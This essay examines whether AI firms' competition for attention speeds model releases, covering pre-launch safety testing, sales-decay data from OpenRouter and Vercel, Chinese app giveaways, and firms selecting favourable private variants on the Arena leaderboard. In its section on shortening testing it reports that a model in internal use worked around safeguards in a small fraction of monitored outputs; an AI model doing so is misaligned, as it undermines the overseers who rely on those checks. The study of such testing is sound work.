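# Competition for visibility among AI firms and its effect on how fast they release models

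## How AI models are released and what visibility means

AI firms compete for visibility, meaning that they compete to get users, software developers, investors and potential employees to know about them and try their models. An AI model is a large neural network that a firm trains on text, images and other data until it can answer questions, write software or carry out long tasks on a computer. Launching a new model is one of the main ways a firm gets noticed. Critics of the industry argue that this gives firms a reason to launch early, before they have properly checked how people could misuse a model or what it might do unprompted. Judging that argument requires knowing what happens between training and launch, and how much a firm gains from attention.

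### Who competes

The best-known American makers of frontier models (models at or near the highest capability available at release) are OpenAI with ChatGPT, Anthropic with Claude, and Google with Gemini. Meta, Microsoft and SpaceXAI compete with them. Google, Meta and Microsoft can fund AI from older businesses such as advertising and office software. OpenAI and Anthropic have no older business and depend on sales and investment, so losing public attention would probably hurt them sooner.

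The Chinese field also mixes established companies (Alibaba, Baidu, Tencent) with younger ones such as DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax. Many of them publish open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run. A firm can quickly correct or withdraw a model that it runs on its own computers, but it cannot recall copies of an open-weight model that people have already downloaded.

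Most small start-ups build for a market that the large firms serve badly. One of them, gnani, put the weights of a model for Indian languages online under a licence that allows almost any use. In its technical report, *A Sovereign, Indic-First, Reasoning Model* (2026), gnani advises anyone who deploys the model to run safety tests in their own language and field before launch.

Releasing a model means making it usable outside the firm, whether through an app, a paid interface for developers, a limited preview, or downloadable weights.

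### From training to launch

Training begins with pretraining, a long run in which the network learns to predict text from a very large collection of it. The resulting network contains a great deal of knowledge but is awkward to use, and post-training then turns it into an assistant. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 describes post-training as an effort to bring the model's behaviour into line with a written statement of values. Post-training also accounts for a growing part of the gains in ability, according to heise online's *AI Safety Report 2026*, a news article on the international expert report of that name. This affects how quickly firms can release models, because a firm can train an existing network further and launch the result as a new model without paying for another pretraining run.

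In safety testing, a firm checks a model before release for dangerous abilities, misuse and misbehaviour by the model itself. Testing can begin before training ends. Anthropic saves snapshots of a model during training and keeps a "helpful-only" version without safeguards. Testers can use this version to learn whether the model is able to answer questions it would otherwise refuse, such as those about nerve agents. Most of Anthropic's published results come from the final snapshots.

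Firms also use new models internally before releasing them. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) divides a model's life into research, internal deployment and external deployment. The company reviews the safety of both the model and its safeguards between stages, according to a Japanese news report on the document, 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026). During internal deployment, OpenAI's staff use the model for real work, where it can access the internet and the company's internal messages and source code. Their experience informs the decision to launch.

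OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) describes how the firm tested GPT-6 Astra, which it launched on 3 September 2026. Astra had to pass an alignment test, which checks whether a model keeps to the limits its makers set, before staff could use it. OpenAI also ran a simulation with more than 54,000 internal coding tasks and counted how often the model was flagged for serious misbehaviour. Testers inside and outside the firm searched for jailbreaks, which are ways of talking a model out of its safeguards. The firm fixed the weaknesses they found, then tested again to make sure that fixes from earlier rounds still worked.

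Outside testers are people or organisations that a firm does not employ, and they usually work at its invitation. Anthropic ran most of the tests on its September models itself. It also gave outside testers versions with and without training against harmful answers, and it used their findings in its launch decision. OpenAI went further in November 2026, when its *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named four organisations (Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire) whose staff would examine its work from within.

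The firm decides how much such testers see, even though a bad finding might delay its launch. Under the OpenAI programme, Apollo's assessors may talk freely only with employees the company has approved in advance, as Huo Jingnan reported in NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). If anyone else at OpenAI approaches them, they must involve the company before discussing anything substantive. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, objected that none of the assessors can read OpenAI's internal messages. OpenAI replied that no standards yet exist for such assessments, that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, and that it expects the relationships to deepen.

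The firm then publishes the results in a system card (some firms call it a model card), which describes the model's abilities, the tests and the safeguards. These documents have grown long, and Anthropic's card for its September models runs to more than 200 pages. It includes unflattering results, such as the finding that the new model is less honest under pressure than its recent predecessors.

The last step is the launch decision, which *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026), a survey of the field, describes as a choice of whether, how and under what conditions to release a model. Each firm has its own procedure, which it usually sets out in a safety framework, its written rules on which dangers it tests for and what it must do before it trains or releases a model. Under the 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, an internal advisory group recommends safeguards,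 the company's leadership, which also answers for sales, approves or rejects the recommendation, and a board committee oversees the decision.

Release conditions can differ between models launched together. In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under stricter protections than the less capable Claude Sonnet 4. Conditions can also differ between customers. Before Astra's launch, OpenAI announced that the model's most advanced hacking abilities would go first to a group of testers. Both companies now release some models to selected partners first, as Ina Fried and Madison Mills noted in Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). Such previews slow a model's spread but still bring the firm publicity, which makes the release date harder to define.

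### Which steps a firm can shorten

Chips and data largely determine how long pretraining takes, so a firm in a hurry will try to save time in the later stages, which are already short. Claude Fable 5.1's knowledge extends to June 2026 and its system card is dated 1 September, so the end of training, the tests on the final version and the writing of the card must have fitted into about three months at most.

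Automated tests are the easiest to speed up, because a firm can pay to run them on more chips. For GPT-5.6, an earlier model, OpenAI used more than 700,000 hours of chip time on an automatic search for jailbreaks. If the search ran on 10,000 chips at once, it would take about three days.

Human testing is harder to speed up. Experts need time to learn a model's weak spots, every repair needs another round of checks, and some faults are so rare that they appear only after long use. While its own staff were using Mythos 5.1, Anthropic found the model working around safeguards in fewer than 0.01 per cent of the outputs it monitored. If the true rate were one in 10,000, a trial of 1,000 tasks would miss the behaviour about nine times in ten (0.9999^1,000 ≈ 0.90). Cutting the period of staff use from a month to a week would make little noticeable difference on launch day, but it would make rare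 faults more likely to be missed.

Firms can also save time by shortening outside testing. *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*, by miclchen, gives the dates for GPT-5. METR, a research organisation that measures what AI systems can do, received a first version on 10 July 2025 and had preliminary results on 1 August. OpenAI launched the model on 7 August. If the preliminary results had shown a serious problem, OpenAI would have had to fix it within six days or postpone the launch.

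A firm can also keep training a model while testers examine an early version, as Google did with Gemini 2.5 Pro. According to Google's technical report, *Gemini 2.5* (2025), outside groups could question a preview version for several weeks but did not test the final one. The smaller Flash models had received no outside testing when Google wrote the report, because its programme focuses on the most capable models and the largest jumps in ability. This is a sensible way to ration scarce testers, but it means a firm that advances in many small steps may rarely trigger an outside test.

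Finally, firms can release a model before publishing its documentation. Fortune (2025) reported in April of that year that Google had released Gemini 2.5 Pro without a model card, and that OpenAI had published the card for its Deep Research tool weeks after the launch. Google said it had tested the model before release. A late card doesn't prove that a firm skipped testing, but outsiders can't tell whether it did until the card is published.

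A shorter process is not always a weaker one, either. A firm that doubles its testing staff or automates a check may finish sooner and learn just as much. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* compares firms' frameworks and finds that many provide for tests during training and after launch as well as before it. The number of days before release is therefore a rough measure of care, though it is often the only one outsiders can get.

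### What visibility is

Visibility is how widely users, developers, investors and recruits know and try a firm or its model. It differs from capability, which is what the model can do, and from market share, which is a firm's portion of the users or spending in a market. A model that a firm keeps internal may be the most capable in the world and have no visibility. Similarly, a coding tool can account for a large part of what programmers spend while remaining unknown to everyone else.

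ChatGPT's launch shows that a company can gain visibility without a leap in capability and before its product gains any market share by revenue. OpenAI opened the chatbot to the public on 30 November 2022, and two months later it had 100 million monthly users. OpenAI had finished training GPT-3.5, the family of models behind ChatGPT, early that year and was already selling developers access to closely related models. The new part was a free chat window that anyone could try. OpenAI became one of the most talked-about companies in the world during those two months, while it charged nothing for ChatGPT.

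AI firms make money from attention in different ways for each audience. Some users pay for subscriptions. Those who do not may still bring in revenue, because a firm can show them advertisements, as OpenAI has done in the free version of ChatGPT since early 2026, and because some of them will ask for the same tool at work. Most users will not consider a model they have never heard of, however good it is.

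Developers pay by the amount of text their programs send to and receive from a model, so one developer with a popular product can bring in as much revenue as thousands of subscribers. Because developers can compare models by test scores and price, fame alone should matter less to them than to the general public. They still have to hear of a model before they try it, and many of them look at new models when they launch.

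Investors fund chips and data centres long before sales could cover the cost. They cannot easily judge how a model works internally, so they treat user numbers, press coverage and places on leaderboards (public rankings of models by test scores or users' votes) as signs of who is ahead. This audience is about to grow, because OpenAI and Anthropic are both heading towards stock market listings, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring*. Shareholders judge a listed company every trading day.

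Recruits bring the skill to build the next model, and the best can choose among employers offering pay packages worth millions of dollars. A firm that people regard as a leader can presumably hire them more easily, or for less, than one that people have stopped talking about.

### The claim in three links

The argument that competition for visibility makes AI less safe depends on three claims: visibility is worth money to AI firms, competition for it makes them release models sooner than they otherwise would, and releasing sooner weakens safety practice.

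Each link can fail independently of the others. Visibility might be valuable but not affect launch dates, if chip supply or the pace of research determines them. Firms might release more often only because they divide the same progress into smaller steps, which would shorten the release gap (the number of days between one release and the next) without rushing any single model. And a firm might well launch early after testing thoroughly, particularly if it expects to lose more attention from a public failure than it would gain from the launch. People who think all three links hold often describe a race to the bottom, in which every firm lowers its safety effort because its rivals do, though all would prefer that none did.

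Sales data and studies of publicity can test the first link. Release dates are evidence about the second, but they show how fast firms release models, not why. Evidence of motive has to come from testimony, company documents and reports of particular launches, which are also the main evidence on the third link. Economic models and experiments can show whether the second and third links follow from stated assumptions about how firms behave, but not whether real firms behave that way.

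## Sales data: how quickly newer models take customers

A firm's gain from launching a strong new model depends on how fast customers move to it and how long they stay. The most detailed sales records come from OpenRouter, a marketplace where software developers buy access to models from nearly every major firm. *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital* (Zhang, Zhang and Xu, 2026) uses those records to measure how quickly a model loses customers once newer models appear.

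### How the study measured sales

OpenRouter's customers pay the developer's list price for each token, a piece of text about as long as a short word, plus a small fee. They can switch models by changing one name in their code. OpenRouter publishes rankings that show how many tokens each model handles. Zhang and colleagues rebuilt the history of these rankings from 437 copies saved by the Internet Archive and took the most recent weeks from OpenRouter's data service. Their data cover 138 weeks, from February 2024 to October 2026, and 358 model versions from 41 developers.

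A version is one fixed set of trained parameters, released on a particular date and sold under a particular name and price. An improved model counts as a new version even if the old one stays on sale. This definition makes the results easier to interpret. Because its parameters are fixed, a version from 2024 answers a question today just as it did then, so if its sales fall, the most likely reason is that buyers' other options have changed.

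Each version's revenue is estimated by multiplying its tokens by its list price, with separate prices for the text a customer sends and the text the model returns. Revenue share is the version's share of the total for all paid versions that week. In the median week, the ten largest versions accounted for 88 per cent of the total.

The capability scores come from Artificial Analysis, an organisation that runs models through a common set of tests. Because the tests change over the years, the study uses item-response modelling, a method from educational testing that puts candidates who sat different exams on one scale. Models scored on both old and new tests link the two. One unit on the scale is one standard deviation, a measure of how widely capability varies among the models on sale. A version counts as "frontier" if it ranked in the top tenth of those available in the week it appeared.

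### How fast a version loses share

Developers need a few weeks to build a new model into their products, so the study measures losses from when a version is four weeks old. From then, the median frontier version loses half its revenue share within twelve weeks and three quarters within twenty. The central estimate for a full year is a loss of 96 per cent, and the other measures range from 91 to 97 per cent. The lowest figure covers only versions still on sale after a year, so it excludes those that firms withdrew sooner.

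OpenAI's GPT-4o followed the usual pattern, climbing to 18 per cent of revenue and then slipping as rivals launched new models, to under 1 per cent a year after its release. Claude 3.5 Sonnet fell much faster. It held more than 80 per cent of paid revenue in early 2025 but lost three quarters of that share within four weeks of Anthropic launching its successor.

A model's income can hold up even as its share falls, if the market is growing. OpenRouter's paid revenue grew about twelvefold during a typical frontier version's first year, so the median version that lasted the year was earning 8 per cent less at the end of the year than in its fourth week. The fall was probably larger in the wider market, because OpenAI's and Anthropic's total revenue grew more slowly than OpenRouter's. If the market had grown at their pace, the same version would have been earning 67 to 78 per cent less than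 in its fourth week.

A version earns most of its money early. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Mistral keep a typical version running for 16 months. They announce its retirement after about 11 months, when it retains 2.5 per cent of its peak share and has earned 88 per cent of the revenue it will ever make on OpenRouter. Zhang and colleagues estimate that training a frontier model costs $100 million to $1 billion. At a 60 per cent margin, the model would have to reach a sales rate of roughly $0.3 billion to $3 billion a year within a month of launch to repay that cost by itself. Few models could do so, but firms can still make a profit because they build several versions on one pretrained network and apply what they learned to the next.

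### Who takes the lost customers

Price cuts explain almost none of the loss of customers. Developers seldom change the price of a model already on sale, and they raise the prices of widely used models as often as they lower them. Buyers do care about price, but firms compete on it mainly by launching better or cheaper models. These launches lowered the price of a given level of capability by about 71 per cent a year.

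Separating the effect of rivals from that of a firm's own new models is harder, because launches hardly ever pause. Each of the leading versions studied faced a comparable or better release from another firm more than once every two weeks. The whole data set contains only 310 four-week periods in which a version faced no such release. Even in those periods, versions lost about 21 per cent of their share on average, compared with 23 per cent in the four weeks after a rival's launch. A simple before-and-after comparison therefore can't show how many customers a particular launch took.

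The authors turned to an accounting method. They took versions at least 26 weeks old whose prices had not changed, and assumed that the appeal of these versions to buyers stays constant. If their combined share falls, the alternatives must have improved, and the share data reveal which alternatives gained. On this method, newer versions from other firms account for 84 per cent of a frontier version's first-year loss and its own maker's newer versions for 14 per cent. A second calculation allows for customers who prefer to stay with one maker when they upgrade. It raises the maker's own part to about a third and leaves rivals at 79 per cent. (The two add up to more than the whole because other terms in the sum offset them.)

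The estimate depends heavily on the assumption that a model's appeal stays constant as it ages. If developers stop thinking about old models, the method will count the resulting loss as a gain for rivals. The share of the loss attributed to rivals stays between 76 and 90 per cent when the authors set the age limit for the comparison group anywhere from 12 to 45 weeks, but it drops to 53 per cent at 52 weeks, where they have fewer versions to work with. It is therefore safer to attribute most of the loss to rivals than to put their share at four fifths.

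Records from 277 applications built on OpenRouter's models also support the main finding. Versions lost share inside the applications that used them, so the losses came from developers switching models rather than from outdated applications losing users. A new frontier version typically became one of an application's ten most-used models within a week of arriving on OpenRouter.

### The demand formula

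Zhang and colleagues summarise buyers' choices in an equation:

ln(sᵢ / s₀) = θkᵢ − λ ln pᵢ + other features

Here sᵢ is the share of tokens going to version i, kᵢ is its capability, and pᵢ is its price. The share s₀ belongs to the "outside option", which covers free models and the many small ones that could not be matched to test scores. The other features include speed and the amount of text a model can take in at once. The number θ measures how strongly buyers respond to capability, and λ measures how strongly they respond to price.

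The authors estimate θ at 2.74, which means that, all else equal, a version one standard deviation more capable has about fifteen times the share (e^2.74 ≈ 15.5, measured against the outside option). They estimate λ at 0.69, so halving the price multiplies the share by only about 1.6. The estimate of λ is uncertain because they found no event that changed prices independently of quality, and their other methods give values up to about 2.

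Suppose three firms each hold 27 per cent of the market and the outside option has the remaining 19. If one firm pulls 0.3 standard deviations ahead, its weight in the formula grows by a factor of e^(2.74 × 0.3), or about 2.28, from 27 to 61.4. The other weights still add up to 73, so the firm's new share is 61.4 / 134.4, or 46 per cent. If it falls 0.3 behind instead, its weight shrinks to 11.9 and its share to 11.9 / 84.9, or 14 per cent. The firm gains 19 points by pulling ahead and loses 13 by falling behind. This asymmetry also shapes the paper's model of when firms release.

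The best models on OpenRouter improved by about 1.03 standard deviations a year, so a gap of 0.3 standard deviations is roughly three and a half months of progress. At that rate, a firm that delayed its next model by a month while everyone else kept advancing would see its share fall from 27 towards 23 per cent. The actual loss from a short delay would be smaller, because buyers take five and a half weeks to make half of their eventual shift, and the firm might use the month to improve the model.

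The formula also predicts how quickly a version that never changes will lose ground:

rate of loss = θ × (1 − sᵢ) × g

where g is the yearly growth in rivals' capability. A typical frontier version has 1.6 per cent of the market, so the rate is 2.74 × 0.984 × 1.03 ≈ 2.78, which amounts to losing 94 per cent of its share in a year (e^−2.78 ≈ 0.06). The accounting method, which does not use θ at all, gives a loss to other products of about 92 per cent. Such close agreement is a good reason to trust the formula for this market.

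But buyers may be growing less sensitive to capability. In a simpler version of the estimate, θ is 3.2 before May 2025 and 2.6 afterwards. The authors suspect this is because traffic has concentrated on a few leading models that differ little.

They also use the formula to ask whether competition makes firms invest too much in better models. They conclude that firms invest too little, because the profit a firm takes from rivals by improving its model is only about three quarters of the benefit that buyers get without paying for it. The calculation includes profits, buyers' gains and the cost of computing, but not any harm from models released without proper testing, so it cannot show whether faster launches are good for society.

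### Which customers leave and which stay

OpenRouter sorts part of its traffic by use. For each use, Zhang and colleagues measured how long a frontier version takes to lose half its share of the tokens, and the times differ greatly.

| Use | Part of classified traffic | Time to lose half its share | Sensitivity to capability (θ) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Programming | 50.7% | 9 weeks | 3.0 |
| Technology | 21.7% | 14 weeks | 2.1 |
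| Science | 10.3% | 15 weeks | 1.7 |
| Role-play | 9.7% | 29 weeks | 2.2 |
| Finance | 2.5% | 19 weeks | 2.2 |
| Translation | 0.9% | no decline | 1.8 |
| Health | 0.8% | 38 weeks | 1.6 |
| Trivia | 0.1% | 37 weeks | 0.5 |

Across all twelve uses, the formula predicts the speed of decline well on average, but programmers leave about 40 per cent faster than it predicts and role-players about 40 per cent more slowly. Programmers have good reason to pay for the best model because a coding agent breaks down when its model makes a mistake, whereas a quiz application still works despite an occasional error.

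Translation is the clearest exception. A frontier version's average share of translation traffic rose from 1.6 per cent in its second month to 3 per cent towards the end of its first year, as new customers kept arriving. Versions more than a year old still handled 12 per cent of translation in 2026, compared with 0.2 per cent of programming. The pressure to launch quickly should therefore be strongest on firms that sell to programmers. Programming is half of OpenRouter's classified traffic, so the overall figure of twelve weeks mostly reflects that use.

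Tunguz, an investor who writes about the software business, similarly thinks the best available model is worth its price for software architecture and security design, but matters less for much other work.

### One developer stays ahead

Individual model versions gain and lose customers within months, but Anthropic had the largest revenue on OpenRouter in 106 of 116 weeks. Its share of revenue ranged from a third to two thirds.

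Anthropic held its position by launching repeatedly. It made eight of the 30 frontier versions that arrived on OpenRouter during those weeks, and the median one came a week after a rival's. A single outstanding model could not have kept it there. GPT-4 led the capability index kept by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, for about a year after March 2023, and no model since has led it for much more than three months. Tunguz (2026) puts a top model's average time in the lead at 41 days.

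A developer's lead in capability fades more slowly than sales of a single version. Zhang and colleagues looked at 47 occasions when a firm's own release moved it up relative to the five leading developers. The average lead shrank from 0.51 standard deviations to 0.33 after six months and 0.20 after a year. The extra revenue did not measurably decline within the year, but the margin of error is wide because there were so few cases.

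Habit, reputation or familiar tools may be part of what keeps customers with one firm, and a firm with those advantages can probably launch a little late without much harm, but it can't stop launching. The formula implies that a developer with 27 per cent of the market would lose almost nine tenths of its share in a year if it released nothing new.

### Vercel's figures for 2026

The cloud company Vercel runs AI Gateway, which, like OpenRouter, passes requests from its customers' applications to hundreds of models. More than 200,000 teams used it during the seven months covered by Vercel's first report on the service's traffic.

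*Teams are moving to new models* (Cawley, November 2026) reported Vercel's finding that AI models have a half-life of six weeks and that most traffic runs on models less than two months old. Zhang and colleagues found a half-life of twelve weeks on OpenRouter when they counted from each version's fourth week, and four weeks when they counted from its peak. Vercel's figure falls between these two, so it does not show that switching has sped up.

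Customers on Vercel's service can also move in large numbers within a month. Vercel's *AI Gateway production index* (2026) for June reports that DeepSeek's share of tokens rose from under 1 per cent in April to 17 per cent in May. Vercel found that by July only Anthropic handled more tokens than DeepSeek.

Spending shifted far less than usage. DeepSeek's models are cheap, and even after its usage jumped in May, it received only about 1 per cent of spending. Anthropic's share of spending was 61 per cent in April, 65 per cent in May and, according to the July edition of the *AI Gateway Production Index*, 61 per cent in June, when it had 32 per cent of the tokens. A firm can gain a lot of usage in a few weeks and still earn very little from it. Revenue may follow later, since open-weight models as a group received nearly 9 per cent of spending in July, more than double their share in June.

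### How readily larger businesses switch

OpenRouter's customers are developers who want to be able to switch models, and they are unusually sensitive to price and capability. Its records do not include large companies that negotiate their own contracts. Zhang and colleagues expect those companies to switch to newer models more slowly. They expect users of consumer apps to switch at least as fast as OpenRouter's customers, because the firm that runs the app changes the default model for them.

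Businesses have practical reasons to be cautious about switching models. Datadog's *State of AI Engineering*, based on records from more than a thousand of the monitoring company's customers, notes that changing models can alter speed, cost and failure rates without any obvious change in the code. A careful company will want to test a new model on its own work before relying on it, and a small saving may not justify the effort.

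Heavy users, on the other hand, are already connected to many models, so adding another is easy. According to Vercel's June report, as reposted on the forum Host Hunters, most applications with more than a million requests use eleven or more models, while the smallest ones generally use one. Using several models also lets a company adopt a new one without dropping an old one. Between August and November 2026, a tenth of the teams in Vercel's *AI model leaderboards* (2026) still used Claude Haiku 4.5, even though the newer Haiku 5.5 was available and more popular.

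In July 2026 Guillermo Rauch, Vercel's chief executive, said that businesses had largely stopped building everything around one AI firm (cxm.world, *Vercel's CEO Just Declared the Single AI Vendor Model Dead*, 2026). His company sells a service that makes switching easy, so he has an interest in this being true, but figures on customer retention are consistent with his claim. Tunguz reports that five months after customers start, software companies keep roughly 90 per cent of them, while AI models keep between high single digits and 40 per cent.

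Some organisations switch to newer models because older ones are withdrawn. In the summer of 2026, Duke University's IT office told staff and students that seven OpenAI models would be removed from its AI service on 23 July and that they had to update their applications before then. Duke OIT's *Action Required* (2026) also recommends a setting named "duke-current" for future compatibility. Forced switches like these add to a new model's traffic, but they don't show that its launch impressed customers.

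The twelve-week half-life is therefore best treated as a figure for customers who can leave easily. Those are the customers a launch can win, so they matter most to a firm choosing a release date. But a firm with many long contracts has less to lose from waiting.

### Being the best and being noticed

The OpenRouter study estimates the value of capability rather than visibility. To estimate θ, Zhang and colleagues compared versions from the same developer so that the fame of OpenAI or Google would not distort the result. When they also allowed each developer's reputation to change from quarter to quarter, θ rose by only 5 per cent, so buyers evidently respond to capability itself. Controlling for reputation in this way also removes most of the evidence in the sales records about the value of a famous name.

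Publicity may still account for part of the response that the authors credit to capability. Firms tend to promote their strongest models hardest, and a launch brings a better product and a burst of attention in the same week, so some buyers may have chosen a version because they had heard more about it.

Vercel's count of the teams that use each model comes closer to measuring visibility. TypeSafe AI launched a model named Jev in September 2026. According to Vercel's *Jev is the fastest-adopted model in AI Gateway history*, Jev reached more than twice the share of teams in its first 24 hours as any other recent launch. Few of those teams can have known by then how well Jev would work in their own products, so many presumably tried it because they had heard about it. By mid-November it was the most widely used model on AI Gateway, with 19 per cent of teams. The ranking counts small and large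 teams equally, so it is evidence that attention leads teams to try a model, but it doesn't show how much revenue follows.

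## Publicity: how large and small firms get noticed

AI firms can attract the kind of attention Jev received by staging a launch, climbing a public ranking, advertising, giving things away, or publishing a model's weights so that other people spread it for them. These methods differ enormously in cost, and only some depend on releasing a model quickly.

### Launches and advertisements

A launch can be cheap because journalists and users do much of the promotion. In March 2025 OpenAI added a new image generator to ChatGPT, and people filled social media with pictures of themselves in the style of the Japanese animation studio Ghibli. On 31 March Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said that ChatGPT had gained a million users in the previous hour. Its first million, in 2022, had taken five days. The attention came from pictures people could show their friends and had little to do with test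 scores.

A firm can also get attention for a model that isn't ready for release. In December 2024 OpenAI held livestreams on twelve working days and used the last one to present test scores for o3, a model it released in April 2025. An early announcement brings publicity without forcing the firm to shorten its testing. It also warns rivals, who in this case had almost four months to respond. A hurried presentation can backfire, as Google's launch of its Bard chatbot did in 2023.

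Firms can advertise without releasing a new model. OpenAI ran its first television advertisement during the Super Bowl in February 2025 and reportedly paid about $14 million for 60 seconds. *China puts tech freebies to the test during Lunar New Year* (Jones, 2026) reports that American firms compete mainly through better models and advertisements that mock each other. Chinese firms have relied much more on gifts.

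### The Lunar New Year giveaways of 2026

Alibaba promised to spend 3 billion yuan ($431 million) to attract users to its Qwen app over the Lunar New Year holiday, according to Reuters' *Alibaba to spend $431 million for Lunar New Year AI push* (2026). Tencent had already set aside 1 billion yuan for its Yuanbao app, and Baidu 500 million. ByteDance offered users of its Doubao app 100,000 prizes, including robots and electric cars, and cash gifts of up to 8,888 yuan, according to The Information.

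SpaceDaily noted that most of the cash prizes in these campaigns were worth only a few cents, but users could earn extra chances to win by talking to the chatbot. The firms were in effect paying people to try their products. According to CGTN (2026), Yuanbao became the top free app in Apple's Chinese store on the day its campaign began, and Qwen later took the top spot after its own campaign began.

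Many of the new users later left. *AI App半年考* (杜 and 罗, 2026), an analysis for the Beijing News, tracked the apps through the first half of the year using figures from the data firm Xsignal. Qwen grew from 72 million monthly users in January to 322 million in February, fell below 200 million once the campaign ended, and passed 200 million again in June. Yuanbao had 79 million in June, almost 40 per cent fewer than in February.

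If the campaign caused all of Qwen's growth between January and June, and Alibaba spent its whole budget, each additional user cost about 23 yuan, or a little over $3. That is a low price for gaining a regular user, but Qwen's users do not open the app very often. The last column below gives figures on this from the research firm QuestMobile, published in 每日经济新闻's *AI入口大战接近尾声？* (2026).

| App | Cash promised for the holiday | Monthly users, June 2026 | Uses per user, September 2026 |
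|---|---|---|---|
| Doubao | prizes and cash, total unknown | 528 million | 72.0 |
| Qwen | 3 billion yuan | just over 200 million | under 20 |
| DeepSeek | none reported | 165 million | 65.9 |
| Yuanbao | 1 billion yuan | 79 million | 38.7 |

The user counts are rough. 凤凰网科技's *QuestMobile发布AI原生APP用户规模榜* (2026) reports QuestMobile's own totals for the first half of 2026, which are lower (382 million for Doubao, 167 million for Qwen and 130 million for DeepSeek) but in the same order.

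Media attention and use can also move in opposite directions. Xsignal and the Beijing News rank apps by how much attention they receive across all media. Doubao led that ranking for nine months, then slipped to third in May and June 2026, as its user count reached a record. One likely reason is that ByteDance can promote Doubao inside Douyin, its Chinese video app. Asia Society credited the link with Douyin for part of Doubao's earlier growth.

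Firms also timed new models around the holiday. Alibaba released one a week before it announced its giveaway and another, Qwen3.5, during the holiday. Baidu released one on 22 January. Because firms cannot move the holiday, a campaign built around it gives managers a reason to resist a late delay for testing. There is no public evidence that any of these firms cut its tests to meet the date.

### How a leaderboard turns votes into a rank

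The best-known public ranking is Arena, formerly called Chatbot Arena and then LMArena, which began in 2023 as a research project at the University of California, Berkeley. A visitor types a request, receives answers from two unnamed models and votes for the better one.

Counting wins would be unfair, because some models face stronger opponents than others. Arena therefore uses the Bradley–Terry model, a statistical method that also ranks players in sports and games. It gives every model a score R and finds the scores that best explain all the votes together. On the scale Arena uses, the chance that model A beats model B is

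P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + 10^((R_B − R_A)/400))

A model that leads another by 100 points should win 64 per cent of the votes between them that are not ties. With a lead of 10 points, it should win just over 51 per cent. Hardly any user would notice so small an advantage, but the model's developer can still announce that it ranks first.

The method assumes that the votes are a fair sample of each model's performance. In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) examined two million of these contests and concluded that some firms had undermined that assumption. Arena let firms test several unreleased variants of a model under false names, see the results, and publish only the variant they chose. In the first three months of 2025, the researchers counted 27 private variants from Meta, all in the weeks before it released its Llama 4 models, and ten from Google. They found none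 from academic laboratories.

A firm would gain from this practice even if all its entries were identical. Suppose a firm enters ten copies of one model and chance shifts their scores with a standard deviation of about 10 points, which is roughly what Arena's margins of error imply for a newly tested model. The best of the ten will score about 15 points too high on average, because the highest of ten random draws tends to lie 1.54 standard deviations above the mean. With 27 copies, the gain would be about 20 points.

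Singh and colleagues tried this on the live site by entering two identical copies of a small model from Cohere, where several of them worked. The copies scored 1,069 and 1,052, with four other models between them. Two different versions of a larger Cohere model scored 1,097 and 1,059, with nine models between them.

Arena replied that the margins of error for the identical copies overlap, so the gap between their scores is just noise. That is correct, but a firm that can pick the luckier copy still moves up four places. Arena had a stronger objection to the paper's simulations. One shows a gain of about 100 points from ten variants, and another shows about 50 points from twenty. The size of the gain depends on how widely the variants' scores are spread, and the authors chose that spread. Arena estimated the real effect at around 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, and said it disappears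 as new votes arrive.

New votes remove luck, but not the advantage a firm gains by choosing the variant whose style voters like best. Arena considers that choice useful because it helps firms find their best model. Whether Arena is right depends on how well voters' tastes match what people need from a model. Arena also denied favouring large firms, saying that any developer may test as many variants as the site has room for. This rule still helps a company that can afford to train dozens of variants more than one that can afford two.

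The two sides also disagreed about data. Firms receive the requests that Arena's visitors send to their models, and Google and OpenAI had each collected about a fifth of the total. When Singh and colleagues trained a model with more of this data, its win rate on a related test rose from 23.5 to 49.9 per cent. Arena pointed out that an AI model judges that test, so the result may not carry over to human votes. Both sides had an interest in the outcome, because Cohere competes with the firms the study criticised and Arena's business depends on people trusting its ranking.

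Private testing may also have encouraged frequent small releases. On 14 November 2024, an experimental Gemini model from Google took first place on the leaderboard. OpenAI replaced it on 20 November with a new version of GPT-4o, and Google regained first place the next day with another Gemini model. Singh and colleagues argue that no firm could have built a second leading model in a week, so Google must have had several variants ready. If so, these releases reflect competition over when to publish models rather than how fast to develop them.

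### Meta's Llama 4

Huang and Palazzolo report in *Llama 4's Rocky Debut* that Meta released Llama 4 on 5 April 2025, after technical problems had delayed it slightly. Arena ranked a version of Llama 4 Maverick as the best open-weight model. Developers soon noticed that the ranked version differed from the one they could download. Meta had entered an "Experimental" version tuned for conversation.

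Arena published more than 2,000 of the contests so that people could judge for themselves. The Decoder found that the experimental version gave longer answers with more formatting and many emoticons. Arena said that Meta should have made the customisation clearer. Heise's *Meta cheats on Llama 4 benchmark* pointed out that Arena's rules had not specifically forbidden customised versions. The label also said "Experimental". Neowin's *Llama 4 maverick* reported that when Arena tested the ordinary version, it ranked below rivals already months old.

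A Meta executive denied that the company had manipulated its results. Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, later told the Financial Times that the results "were fudged a little bit" and that the team had used different models for different tests, according to The Decoder's *You certainly don't tell a researcher like me what to do*. He had little to do with building Llama 4, and he was leaving Meta on bad terms when he gave the interview. He also said that Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, lost confidence in everyone involved and sidelined the company's whole generative AI group. If so, the inflated rank hurt the people responsible far more than an honest but mediocre rank would have.

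### What has changed since

Arena's rules as of April 2026, *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, close part of the gap. If a firm tested a model privately, Arena now labels its score "preliminary" until enough people have voted on it after its release. Arena also publishes a list of retired models. Firms may still test several variants and choose among them.

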